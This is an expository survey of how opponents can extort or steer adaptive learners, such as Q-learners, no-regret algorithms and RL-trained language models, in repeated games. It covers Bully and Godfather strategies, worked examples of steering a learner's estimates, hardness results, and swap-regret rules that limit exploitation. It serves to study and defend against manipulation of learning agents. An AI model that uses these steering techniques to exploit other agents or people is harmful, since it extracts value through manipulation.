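Brown and MacKay find that foresight need not help against an opponent with a fixed rule. When they let the second seller care about future profits, giving in remains an equilibrium, because the price it charges today does not affect the rule it will face tomorrow. They add that there may then be other equilibria in which both sellers react to the history of play.

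Planning helps if the manipulator might give up and the planner's model includes that possibility. The planner therefore needs an opponent model, which represents the manipulator as an agent that punishes because it expects punishment to work and that may stop when it doesn't. A model that only links refusals to attacks is not enough. Christiano's claim is therefore right about a planner that treats the manipulator as part of the environment, but too strong if it is meant to cover every agent that plans.

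### Why a reward learner doesn't learn to resist

Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, notes that a target that detects implicit extortion can take steps against it. He infers that a successful attack would need a very capable adversary that knows how to hide what it is doing, and such adversaries may not exist. But hiding can be easy in some cases, such as Christiano's example of a manipulator that runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product. The company may be unable to tell the campaign apart from customers who honestly dislike the changes. A simple reward learner also has no mechanism for detecting extortion, so an adversary has to hide only from the people who oversee the learner.

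Another defence is vindictiveness, which Christiano thinks helps people resist extortion, though not reliably. In reply to a comment, he says that designers could give a reinforcement learning agent the same trait by changing its reward function. In his example, the target would refuse if it received a bonus worth more than $50 for refusing. But the designers would have to restrict the bonus to cases of extortion, or the agent would turn down good offers too, so someone would again have to recognise extortion.

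An agent could also choose its policy for its effect on would-be extorters. When an extorter is sure to punish refusal, paying usually has the best consequences, so it is the right choice under causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause. But a reputation for paying can attract more extortion. Suppose that every potential extorter targets a known payer, but only a share s target a known refuser, out of ignorance or stubbornness. Always paying costs the target $100 per potential demand, and always refusing costs it an average of $150 × s, so refusing is better if s is below two thirds.

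Christiano says that updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies instead of single acts, typically avoids extortion for this reason, if the agent recognises what is happening. If extorters choose their targets by past behaviour, even an agent that follows causal decision theory has reason not to look like an easy victim.

An ordinary reward learner could in principle learn from experience that resisting extortion brings more reward. To do so, it would have to work out which of its earlier actions led to a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. How far back it can trace a reward affects both whether it gives in and whether it can learn to resist.

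Delayed punishment can deter a model-free agent only if the agent has some ability to connect its actions with later results. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices against a rival that copied their last price, so the rival matched any price cut one period later. When training gave each action credit for later profits, with a discount factor of 0.9, the models learned to keep their prices at the monopoly level. When it gave credit only for the current period's profit, they undercut the rival until prices reached the competitive level.

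Refusing benefits the target only if it gives enough weight to later demands. Suppose that Christiano's manipulator will give up for good after N refusals in a row. Until then, refusing costs the target $50 more per demand than paying, and afterwards the target saves $100 per demand. If it discounts each later demand by a factor γ, refusing is worthwhile only if γ^N is greater than 1/3. With γ at 0.9, the manipulator must give up within ten refusals, and with γ at 0.99, within 109. The target would also have to discover by trial and error that repeated refusal ends the demands. If it refuses one demand in ten at random, the chance that it refuses any given ten consecutive demands is one in ten billion.

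The damage to the program's reputation is even harder to learn from. A payment today might attract a new extorter months later. Christiano argues that this delay is longer than the time over which the program adjusts its policy, so it cannot learn that the payment caused the harm. Random exploration doesn't solve this, because an occasional refusal among many payments barely changes what extorters expect, and so the program never gets to compare a reputation for paying with one for refusing.

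### Do extorters need a longer horizon?

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that carrying out extortion seems to require thinking about long-term consequences, on a time scale similar to that needed to resist it. The commenter asked who the extorters would be if reinforcement learning cannot handle such consequences. Christiano replied that they could be people, AI systems trained to imitate people, or reinforcement learning agents whose reward function encourages extortion.

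His remarks on evolution suggest that a difference in horizon does matter. Evolution has no defence against extortion, but only a manipulator that plans over many generations of its target can exploit it, and few can do so. People can do it to bacteria, for example. When bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic, doctors may take extra trouble to wipe them out with a second, which in effect punishes the population for developing resistance.

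More recent experiments suggest that an agent can learn to punish without planning, at least over short periods. Tran and Yu tested this with a rival that undercut the monopoly price about half the time, unless a costly price war deterred it for ten periods. Starting a war would have been profitable, but their main language model did not learn to do so in any of nine training runs. In each run, the model tried a war at most 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to the rival's cuts. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to wage the war in 49 of 50 runs, but with thirty times as much experience. With the same amount of experience as the language models, they learned it in only one of 50 runs.

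*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) reports a similar pattern among trading agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. When the experimenters forced one agent to deviate in its first trade, the other sold faster over the next few steps, which pushed down the price while the deviating agent still had assets to sell. This is consistent with punishment, though an agent might also sell faster to protect itself. Neither experiment involved demands for payment, but they show that a punisher may need only a horizon of several rounds and enough chances to try punishing. A target needs much more than that to learn the value of its reputation.

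Christiano had argued that any agent can practise implicit extortion, so it wastes resources without shifting the balance of power. The commenter also objected that agents able to handle long-term consequences might gain at the expense of those that can't. Christiano agreed that this was possible but called the effect less important than the added conflict, and he softened his claim to say that extortion "doesn't seem to have a big effect" on the balance.

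### Extortion, bad weather and trade

Another objection was that basic reinforcement learning doesn't separate agents from the rest of the environment. People learn differently when rain follows the appearance of clouds than when water balloons follow the appearance of a boy called Calvin. Christiano doubted that agents deserve special treatment, since "agent" may not be a natural category. In his view, the target fails because it has a bad decision theory and too little foresight, and doesn't notice that its own behaviour invites extortion. The reply was that people find concepts such as "agent" and "extortion" very useful, and that a decision theory that didn't need them might be impossible to compute outside toy problems.

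Under both positions, the target still has to find out whether the harm depends on how it would respond. Christiano says that a threat occurs because someone expects it to change the target's behaviour, whereas rain falls whether or not anyone carries an umbrella.

Separating extortion from trade is harder. A commenter pointed out that in both cases people pay only because they expect to be better off than if they didn't, and gave the examples of paying $5 for a hamburger, paying $60 to stop someone from putting a lock on your storage unit, and tipping every day so that your latte isn't made with less care. Christiano distinguishes the two by what happens when others expect you to pay. If they expect you to pay for hamburgers, they will offer you hamburgers and you are better off, whereas if they expect you to pay extorters, they will extort you and you are worse off. The latte is still a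 difficult case because the answer depends on how much care the barista would have taken if nobody tipped. Christiano accepts that the boundary is blurry but doubts that his argument depends on exactly where it lies.

By this test, a manipulator that follows his advice to start with rewards is a trading partner at first and an extorter later. The learner benefits if others know it will pay $10 for a $20 reward, but suffers if they know it will pay $10 to avoid a $20 punishment. Paying is $10 better than refusing in both cases, so the learner can't tell from its estimates that the relationship has changed.

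## Manipulating a learner over a repeated game

The manipulator in Christiano's examples changes what its target has learned by harming it. An opponent in a repeated game can also change what a learner has learned through ordinary moves, because they affect the learner's payoffs and therefore its stored values. If the opponent knows how those values change, it can take those changes into account when planning its moves. A simpler opponent can benefit without tracking the values, by following a rule that gives it high payoffs once the learner has adapted to it.

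### Bully and Godfather

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) tested two such rules against Q-learners. Bully always plays the action that earns it the most after its opponent has adapted, so in Chicken it always drives straight. Godfather looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee on their own. It plays its half of the pair if the opponent played the other half in the previous round. Otherwise it plays whatever limits the opponent to the amount the opponent could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

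One Q-learner was stateless, and the other used its own previous action as its state. Both had a learning rate of 0.1 and acted at random in 10 percent of rounds. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds and over 100 matches. In every game, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player cooperated, the cooperator received 0 and the defector 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1.5 and 3.5 in Chicken, and 0 and 2 in the Stag Hunt. The table gives the average payoff of the learner's opponent.

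| Game | Learner | Opponent: same kind of learner | Opponent: Bully | Opponent: Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Stateless | 1.431 | 2.850 | 1.387 |
| Stag Hunt | Remembers its last action | 1.662 | 2.850 | 2.805 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stateless | 1.179 | 1.202 | 1.383 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Remembers its last action | 1.204 | 1.198 | 2.947 |
| Chicken | Stateless | 2.452 | 3.375 | 2.849 |
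| Chicken | Remembers its last action | 2.868 | 3.374 | 2.948 |

In Chicken, both learners learned to swerve against Bully and earned about 1.5 per round. Bully never reacts to what a learner does, so the learner needs no memory to find its best response. Bully's fixed play helps the learner in the Stag Hunt, where Bully always hunts the stag and the learner does too. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects, and neither side gains.

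Godfather punishes a defection one round later. The stateless learner credits each payoff to the action it has just taken, so it cannot link the punishment to the defection. The learner with a memory can make that link, and it learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the stateless learner still cooperated with Godfather much of the time. Littman and Stone suggest that it kept trying defection, which brought high payoffs at first but then stopped doing so, and that it then went back to cooperating for a while.

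Littman and Stone remark that an agent may gain from convincing others that it cannot recognise the effects of its actions well enough to be worth threatening. Their own results show that this inability can also lower its payoff. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' total payoffs within one round's winnings of each other, so the stateless learner must also have earned about 1.4 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, less than half of what the other learner earned. The stateless learner was also no safer from Bully than the other learner was.

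They also thought a better strategy might exist against the stateless learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent would teach the learner to cooperate, exploit it for several rounds, and return to cooperating before it unlearned cooperation. The opponent would need to know the learner's exact update rule and settings to build such a strategy.

### Steering a Q-learner

The earlier pricing game shows how this could work. Suppose a stateless Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.05 always takes the action with the higher estimate. Its estimates are 3 for the high price and 1 for the low price, matching what each seller earns when both charge the same price.

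A rival that undercuts this learner earns 4 and leaves it with nothing, so the learner's estimate for the high price falls by 5 percent. After 22 undercuts in a row, the estimate would be below 1, and the learner would switch to the low price, leaving the rival at most 1 per round. To prevent this, the rival can charge the high price whenever another undercut would push the estimate below 1. The rival earns 3 instead of 4 in that round, and the estimate moves back toward 3. It must do this in about 36 percent of rounds, so it averages about 3.6 per round while the learner averages about 1.1. The Stackelberg value of this game is only 1, because the low price is the learner's best response to any commitment.

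The learner would have earned 1 more in every round by charging the low price, whatever the rival did. It does not learn this because it updates only its estimate for the action it takes, and it last updated its estimate for the low price when the rival was also charging the low price.

Arslantas and colleagues computed strategies of this kind for a learner that uses the softmax rule and starts with all its estimates at 0. Their fully informed manipulator keeps its own copy of the estimates, so the earlier history of the game wouldn't improve its predictions of what the learner will do. This makes the manipulator's task a Markov decision process, a problem in which the best action depends only on the current state. Dynamic programming solves it by calculating each state's value, given the states that can follow.

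The estimates can take any value within a range, so there are infinitely many states. Arslantas and colleagues divided the range of each estimate into 100 equal intervals and treated all the values in an interval as the same. A learner with two actions then has 10,000 possible states, and one with four actions has 100 million. They also proved a limit on how much this rounding can distort the calculated value of a state:

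error ≤ Δ × √n × M / (τ × (1 − γ)³)

Here Δ is the largest total rounding error in the estimates, n is the number of actions the learner has, M is the largest payoff, τ is the softmax setting and γ is the manipulator's discount factor. The paper uses τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.8. For two actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, Δ is 0.01 and the limit is about 177. The manipulator's total discounted payoff can never exceed 5, so the limit guarantees nothing at these settings. The formula does show that a fine enough grid will work, but the evidence that the method works comes from simulations.

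The experiments used 100 trials with a learning rate of 0.05. When two Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 95 percent of the time. When the manipulator replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60 percent, because the manipulator defected while getting the learner to cooperate. The manipulator's utility was 0.2051, compared with 0.1041 for a Q-learner in its place. In a randomly generated zero-sum game with four actions per player, manipulation raised utility from 0.4465 to 0.5340.

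These utilities are discounted sums. With a discount factor of 0.8, the rounds after the 20th carry only about 1 percent of the weight, so the utilities mostly reflect the opening of the game, when the learner has little experience. The cooperation rates weight every round equally, so they are a better measure of long-run play.

A manipulator can also make the learner better off. Arslantas and colleagues tested three-player games in which two players were always Q-learners. When all three had the same interests, each earned 0.1593 if the third player was also a Q-learner and 0.2396 if it was a manipulator. When the third player's interests were opposed to the learners' interests, manipulation cut the learners' payoff from 0.1470 to 0.0810.

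In another test, two players with opposed interests played alongside a Q-learner. One of them earned 0.4995 by manipulating when its adversary was also a Q-learner, and 0.5092 when its adversary also planned. If the calculations were exact, it would earn at least as much against the Q-learning adversary as against the planning one, so differences of about 0.01 in these results may come from rounding or chance. The gains from manipulation in the other tests are several times larger.

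### Steering a learner that has no regret

The Q-learner in the pricing game had a regret of 1 per round, whereas a learner whose average regret vanishes would have moved to the low price. Deng, Schneider and Sivan show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that an opponent can also manipulate some learners with vanishing average regret. They consider mean-based learners, which keep a running total of what each action would have earned and nearly always play an action whose total is close to the highest. Several standard algorithms with vanishing regret are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × total), where η is the learning rate.

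Their example is a game in which the manipulator chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The manipulator's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the manipulator loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

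The manipulator can do better by changing its play partway through. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the manipulator plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The table tracks a learner that always plays the action with the highest total.

| Rounds | Manipulator plays | Learner plays | Manipulator earns | Left's total at the end | Middle's total | Right's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
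| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

Once the manipulator switches to Bottom, Middle is the learner's best reply, but its total is 500 below zero and rises by only 1 per round, so it does not catch up with Right until the game ends. Left loses its lead of 50 in 50 rounds. For the remaining 450 rounds Right has the highest total, so the learner plays it and the manipulator earns 2 per round.

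This comes to 0.9 per round. For longer games, Deng and colleagues replace 0.1 with a smaller number, so the learner abandons Left sooner after the switch and the manipulator's average approaches 1. Mean-based learners may choose differently when two totals are close, but in a long game this affects only a small share of the rounds.

The learner earns 50 in the first half, loses it over the next 50 rounds, and earns 0 after that. Its regret is zero, since no single action played throughout would have given it a total above 0. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned that much more by playing Middle in every round in which it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that a manipulator cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner keeps its swap regret small. The manipulator also cannot beat that value in the long run against a learner with vanishing regret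 if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions.

The mean-based learner uses its totals to choose actions, as the Q-learner uses its estimates. Only the differences between the totals affect the choice, so two numbers describe the learner's state in this game. We can picture the state as a point on a map with three regions, one for each action the learner might take. Each of the manipulator's actions moves the point in a fixed direction and earns the manipulator a payoff that depends on which region the point is in. In the example, the manipulator first moves the point deep into Left's region, then across Right's region toward the border with Middle's.

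Deng and colleagues considered a manipulator that fixes its plan in advance. They proved that the most it can guarantee against every mean-based learner is the average payoff on the best path across this map. They did not find a general method for computing that path. They conjectured that the manipulator needs at most as many steps as the learner has actions, either in a single pass or in a repeating pattern.

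### Timing and patience

The manipulator in this example has to know how long the game will last. If play continued after round 1,000, the learner would switch to Middle, and the manipulator would lose 2 per round by playing Bottom. It could limit its losses by playing Top slightly more often than Bottom, which would keep the learner on Right, but it would then earn close to 0 per round and its average would fall. To earn 0.9 per round over 10,000 rounds, it would have to play Top for the first 5,000. If the game ended after round 5,000, it would have earned nothing.

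A manipulator needs more patience when the learner responds slowly. In the pricing game, the rival gives up 1 in a single round to keep its income from falling from about 3.6 to 1, which is worthwhile even if it cares little about the distant future. Arslantas and colleagues used a fairly impatient manipulator in their experiments, with a discount factor of 0.8, which gives all future rounds together only four times the weight of the current one.

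Moving a slow learner takes much longer. If the learner in the three-column game uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.01, Left becomes 20 times as likely as Right only when its total payoff is about 300 higher. The gap grows by 0.1 per round, so this takes 3,000 rounds. Until then, the learner often plays Right against Top, and the manipulator loses 2 each time.

The method also depends on the learner having a long memory. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) includes learners that count their opponent's actions only over a recent window of rounds. If the learner in the 1,000-round example remembered only the last 100 rounds, Middle would catch up with Right 50 rounds after the switch to Bottom. The manipulator would earn 2 per round for about 40 rounds, or about 80 in total instead of 900.

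### Manipulators with incomplete knowledge

These manipulators need different amounts of information. Bully needs only the two players' payoffs. The manipulator in the three-column game must also know the game's length and that its opponent is a mean-based learner, but it doesn't need to know the exact update rule or observe the learner's actions. To control a Q-learner's estimates as precisely as Arslantas and colleagues do, a manipulator needs the payoffs, the update rule and its settings, the learner's starting estimates and a full record of play.

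All of them assume that the opponent adapts. Littman and Stone point out that when two Bullies meet in Chicken, both defect, and each earns 1 in the paper's version of the game.

A rival can also lose profit by being wrong about the learner's settings. Suppose the rival in the pricing game thinks the learning rate is 0.05 when it is really 0.1. It expects to undercut the learner 21 times before the learner's estimate for the high price gets close to 1, but the 11th undercut brings the estimate below 1. The rival discovers its mistake when the learner switches to the low price, and it then cannot raise the estimate until the learner happens to try the high price again.

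*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a manipulator that does not know the learner's payoffs and wants only to reach its Stackelberg value. The manipulator cannot guarantee this if it knows only that the learner's average regret vanishes. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the manipulator uses, some learner with vanishing regret will hold it below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. The manipulator fails because it cannot accurately infer the learner's payoffs from the learner's behaviour.

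The manipulator can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. In Zhang and colleagues' method, it uses a small share of the rounds to estimate the learner's payoffs, then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for error. In the earlier Stackelberg example, the row player wanted to choose Up as often as possible without making the column player switch from Right to Left, which happens when Up's share passes one half. Choosing Up 45 percent of the time would earn the row player 2.45 per round, close to the maximum of 2.5, while choosing it 55 percent of the time would earn only 0.55. It is therefore much better to err on the low side.

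In one case that Zhang and colleagues solve, the learner has two actions and always adjusts its play in the direction that raises its payoff. A manipulator can hold its own strategy fixed and see which way the learner moves, which reveals the action the learner prefers. That preference switches at some cutoff in the manipulator's strategy. Each test can halve the range where the cutoff could lie, so ten tests could locate it to within 0.001.

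A manipulator that knows very little could try several strategies and keep whichever works best. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) points out that each trial also gives the opponent a chance to learn. In its example, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two, which leaves the player in a losing position. The player can reply by taking one stone or two, and wins only if the opponent then makes a mistake. If the opponent makes the same mistake in several games and then learns the right answer, the player's past wins will overstate how well that reply will do in the next game.

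### The difficulty of finding the best manipulation

Even a manipulator that knows everything may be unable to compute its best strategy. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove this for learners that use multiplicative weights in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. Their result assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that no fast method exists for a large family of hard search problems. If so, no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the number of rounds) can always find a sequence of moves close to the best one. Every such algorithm will, in some games, fall short of the best sequence by at least a fixed amount per round.

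The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the best route that visits every city once. Assos and colleagues construct games in which the manipulator's actions correspond to journeys between pairs of cities. Any fast method for finding a nearly optimal manipulation in these games could also be used to find a nearly optimal route quickly, which is known to be hard to do.

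*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to manipulators that can randomise in each round. In its games, the manipulator has to spend rounds preparing the learner for each reward it wants to collect. Some preparations interfere with others, so to do well it has to find a large set that are all compatible, which is another hard search problem. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* also includes hardness results for learners that choose whichever action has the best record, whether or not their memory is limited.

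These proofs concern the worst case. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that their proof uses specially built games in which the number of actions grows with the length of the game. They leave open whether the difficulty would remain after small random changes to the payoffs. Assos and colleagues list several cases that earlier researchers had solved efficiently, including multiplicative weights in games with two actions per player, learners with a small memory, and some kinds of auctions and contracts.

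The manipulator's problem is also easy in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that it can play its best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round, without planning ahead. Its total payoff is then within the learner's regret bound of the best possible, so if the learner's average regret approaches zero, the manipulator's average shortfall does too.

A manipulator also doesn't need the best strategy to profit. In the three-column game it needs to change its action only once, and in Chicken, the Bully strategy never changes its action. A Stackelberg strategy is easy to compute when the payoffs are known, and the strategy works against any learner with vanishing regret. The difficulty of the general problem therefore limits how much a manipulator can be sure of extracting, but doesn't guarantee that the learner is safe. *Non-manipulability and Approachability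 Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that, in general games with several learners, it is computationally hard to make the group as a whole impossible to manipulate while keeping each learner's regret small.

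## Learning rules that limit what an opponent can gain

A designer can block much of this manipulation by changing how the learner updates and chooses actions. Some learning rules that neither plan nor model the opponent provably limit what any opponent can gain in the long run. The proofs apply to different games and use different definitions of gain.

### Regret and the need for randomness

Most of these proofs concern regret, the learner's shortfall against the best single action in hindsight. Averaged over n rounds, it is

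regret = (1/n) × [maxₐ Σ uᵢ(a) − Σ uᵢ(aᵢ)]

where aᵢ is the action the learner took in round i and uᵢ(a) is what action a would have earned in that round. A "no-regret" rule is one whose average regret approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

A rule without randomness cannot achieve this. Hartline's example is "follow the leader", which always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far. If the payoffs alternate in the right way, the rule always switches to the better action one round too late.

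| Round | Rule takes | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | Action 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 3 | Action 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 4 | Action 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 1.5 |

After 1,000 rounds, follow the leader has earned nothing, while always playing action 1 would have earned 500, so the average regret is 0.5 per round. Follow the leader works very well when each round's payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, but an opponent has no reason to produce such payoffs.

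Every other deterministic rule has the same weakness. An opponent that knows the rule can predict the next action and, if the game allows it, give that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. The learner then gets 0 in every round. It must take at least one of its actions in no more than half of the rounds, so always choosing that action would have averaged at least 0.5 per round. In matching pennies, the opponent would win every round. Planning does not prevent this if the opponent can reproduce the planner's calculations.

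### Rules that randomise

Multiplicative weights avoids this trap. In the alternating example, the two totals never differ by more than half a point, so with a low learning rate the rule takes each action about half the time and earns almost 0.5 per round. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and a suitable learning rate, its expected regret is at most

2h × √(ln k / n)

For two actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, this comes to 0.017 per round after 10,000 rounds.

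But the rule requires what every action would have earned, and a seller that sees only its own profit does not know what another price would have brought in. Exp3, an adaptation of multiplicative weights, needs only the payoff of the action it took. It divides that payoff by the probability of choosing the action and records 0 for every other action. For example, if an action always earns 0.6 and Exp3 chooses it with probability 0.2, Exp3 records 0.6/0.2 = 3 for it in a fifth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to the action's true payoff of 0.6.

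Dividing by a very small probability would produce enormous records, so Exp3 also picks an action at random in a small share of rounds. Hartline quotes a regret bound of 2.63h × √(k ln k / n) for Exp3. In the example with two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.031, so the missing information nearly doubles the bound.

Exp3 is model-free because it keeps a running score for each action and does not simulate outcomes. Q-learning with the softmax rule also randomises, but it has no comparable guarantee because it assumes payoffs come from a fixed distribution.

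The learner's randomness also has to stay hidden from the opponent. Another no-regret rule gives each action a random head start, then picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, counting the head start. Hartline points out that drawing the head starts once is enough only if the payoffs are fixed in advance. Against an opponent that reacts, the learner should draw them again in every round, because the opponent could otherwise gradually infer them from the learner's moves.

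### Protection in constant-sum games

In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, low regret is enough to hold the opponent's long-run average to its minimax value. Deng and colleagues prove this by treating the opponent's moves over the whole game as a mixture, such as 60 percent tails in matching pennies. Against any mixture, at least one fixed action earns the learner its own minimax value or more. In this example, always showing tails would earn the row player 0.2 per round. A no-regret learner earns nearly as much as the best fixed action, and because the payoffs have a constant sum, the opponent can average only slightly more than its own minimax value.

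Payoffs in matching pennies span a range of 2, so Exp3 limits an opponent to an average gain of at most 0.062 per round over 10,000 rounds. The opponent can take 0.4 per round from a fixed policy that shows heads 70 percent of the time. The Exp3 bound holds even if the opponent knows the learner's rule, its current odds and every past move, as long as it cannot predict the next random draw. A fixed policy of showing heads half the time would do better, but its designer would have to know the game and solve it.

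### Swap regret

When the payoffs do not add up to a constant, low regret can leave a learner open to manipulation, as the game with the columns Left, Middle and Right showed. The guarantee that works there uses a stricter comparison:

swap regret = (1/n) × max_f Σ [uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − uᵢ(aᵢ)]

Here f is a rule that replaces each action with another, or keeps it, in every round where the learner took it. In the three-column game, replacing Right with Middle gains about T/2 over T rounds, so the average swap regret is close to 0.5.

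Deng and colleagues prove that low swap regret limits the opponent to its Stackelberg value. They group the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the opponent's moves form some mixture, and low swap regret means that Right was nearly the best reply to it. The opponent therefore earned about as much in those rounds as if it had committed to the mixture and the learner had best-responded. By definition, no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner played Left and to those where it played Middle, so the limit holds for the whole game. The proof also covers opponents that adapt their moves to what the learner does.

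A learner with only two actions gets this protection from low ordinary regret. The only ways to change its play are to always take the first action, always take the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so if neither of those gains anything, exchanging the actions can't either.

In the previous section's two-action pricing game, a rival earned about 3.6 per round by steering a Q-learner. Suppose Exp3 sets the learner's price instead. The high price always earns the learner 1 less than the low price, so its average regret equals the share of rounds in which it charges the high price. With payoffs from 0 to 4, the bound on this regret is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds. Even if the rival undercut every high price, it would average at most 1.37, and this limit would fall toward the Stackelberg value of 1 as the game continued.

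With three or more actions, the learner needs a rule designed for swap regret. Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that runs one copy of a no-regret rule for each action. The copy for Right learns whether another action would have been better in the rounds when the learner played Right. Each copy gives a probability for every action, and the learner combines these so that its probability of using a copy equals its probability of playing that copy's action. With two actions, for example, the copy for Left might give Left a probability of 0.9, and the copy for Right might give Left a probability of 0.3. The learner then plays Left with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

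This prevents the manipulation in the three-column game, which relied on Middle's losses from the first half. The copy for Right has almost no record of those rounds, because the learner was playing Left. Once the learner starts playing Right against Bottom, this copy records 1 per round for Middle and 0 for Right, and it soon recommends Middle.

The extra protection slows learning somewhat. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and feedback on what every action would have earned, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.036 for swap regret and 0.021 for ordinary regret. Designers can also combine the method with the one behind Exp3, so that a learner that observes only the payoffs it receives can keep its swap regret low.

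### Is low swap regret necessary?

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues proved the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022). If some sequence of payoffs gives a learner a total swap regret of R, there is a game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds.

The proof constructs a game in which the opponent gains from the learner's mistakes. The opponent can reproduce the bad sequence of payoffs, and in each round it earns half of what the learner would have gained by making the swap. In the 1,000-round example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds where Middle would have earned 1 more. If we keep the learner's payoffs but give the opponent half of that gain, the opponent earns 225 by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom. The opponent's Stackelberg value is at most 0, because a learner that best-responds never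 plays Right when Middle would be better.

A learner with high swap regret may still be safe in some games, such as constant-sum games. But a designer who does not know what the learner's opponents want cannot rule out that an opponent will benefit from the learner's mistakes.

### Private information and games with several moves

These results apply to games in which each player makes one choice per round and the learner has no private information. In a Bayesian game, the learner knows something the opponent does not, as when a buyer knows what an item is worth to her. In an extensive-form game, such as poker, players make several moves in sequence. Learners can do very badly in such games. Hartline recounts a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues in which a seller takes the entire surplus from a buyer that uses a mean-based rule.

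Mansour and colleagues show that in some simple games, an opponent can beat its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round even if the buyer runs a separate low-swap-regret rule for each value the item could have.

The buyer now chooses a plan that sets a bid for each possible value of the item. The difficulty is that different mixtures of plans can produce the same bid probabilities. Suppose she bids high half the time, whatever the item is worth to her. She could be mixing "always bid high" with "always bid low", or "bid high only for valuable items" with "bid high only for less valuable ones". Replacing a plan in the first mixture would change her bids differently from replacing a plan in the second. Mansour and colleagues define polytope swap regret using the mixture that makes the learner's regret smallest. They prove that keeping this regret low is enough to hold the opponent to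 its Stackelberg value.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, showed that a learning rule limits what an opponent can gain if and only if it keeps a quantity they call profile swap regret low. To calculate it, the average record of both players' behaviour is divided into parts, each with one fixed strategy per player. The regret is the total the learner would have gained by best-responding in every part, using the division that makes this total smallest.

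This condition is exact for a learner that sees the opponent's strategies. A learner that sees only what its own strategies would have earned needs low polytope swap regret, which is harder to achieve. Model-free agents often have even less information.

For learners that do see the opponent's strategies, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. Over T rounds, an opponent's total gain above the Stackelberg value grows at most in proportion to √T, so its average gain above that value per round shrinks toward zero. Calculating the profile swap regret of a record of play is NP-hard, but the algorithm can keep this regret low without calculating it.

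### What the guarantees leave exposed

An opponent that gets only its Stackelberg value can still leave the learner with a bad outcome. In Chicken, if the opponent always drives straight, the learner does best by swerving, which loses it 1 and gives the opponent its Stackelberg value of 1. A learner that kept driving straight would lose 10 per round, a regret of 9 per round, so any no-regret rule will learn to swerve.

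The same is true of extortion. In Christiano's example, the target loses $100 by paying and $150 by refusing. A target that always refused would have a regret of $50 per demand, so a target following a no-regret rule has to pay nearly every time. The extorter's Stackelberg value is close to $150 per demand, so guaranteeing that the extorter will earn no more than this does little to help the target.

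Convergence can also be slow. With 15 possible prices and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound for Exp3 falls to 0.01 only after about 2.8 million rounds. The rule may do better than its bound, but it isn't guaranteed to.

An opponent can gain a lot even when the learner's regret is small. Hartline gives a game where this happens. In the version shown here, the opponent chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

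| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

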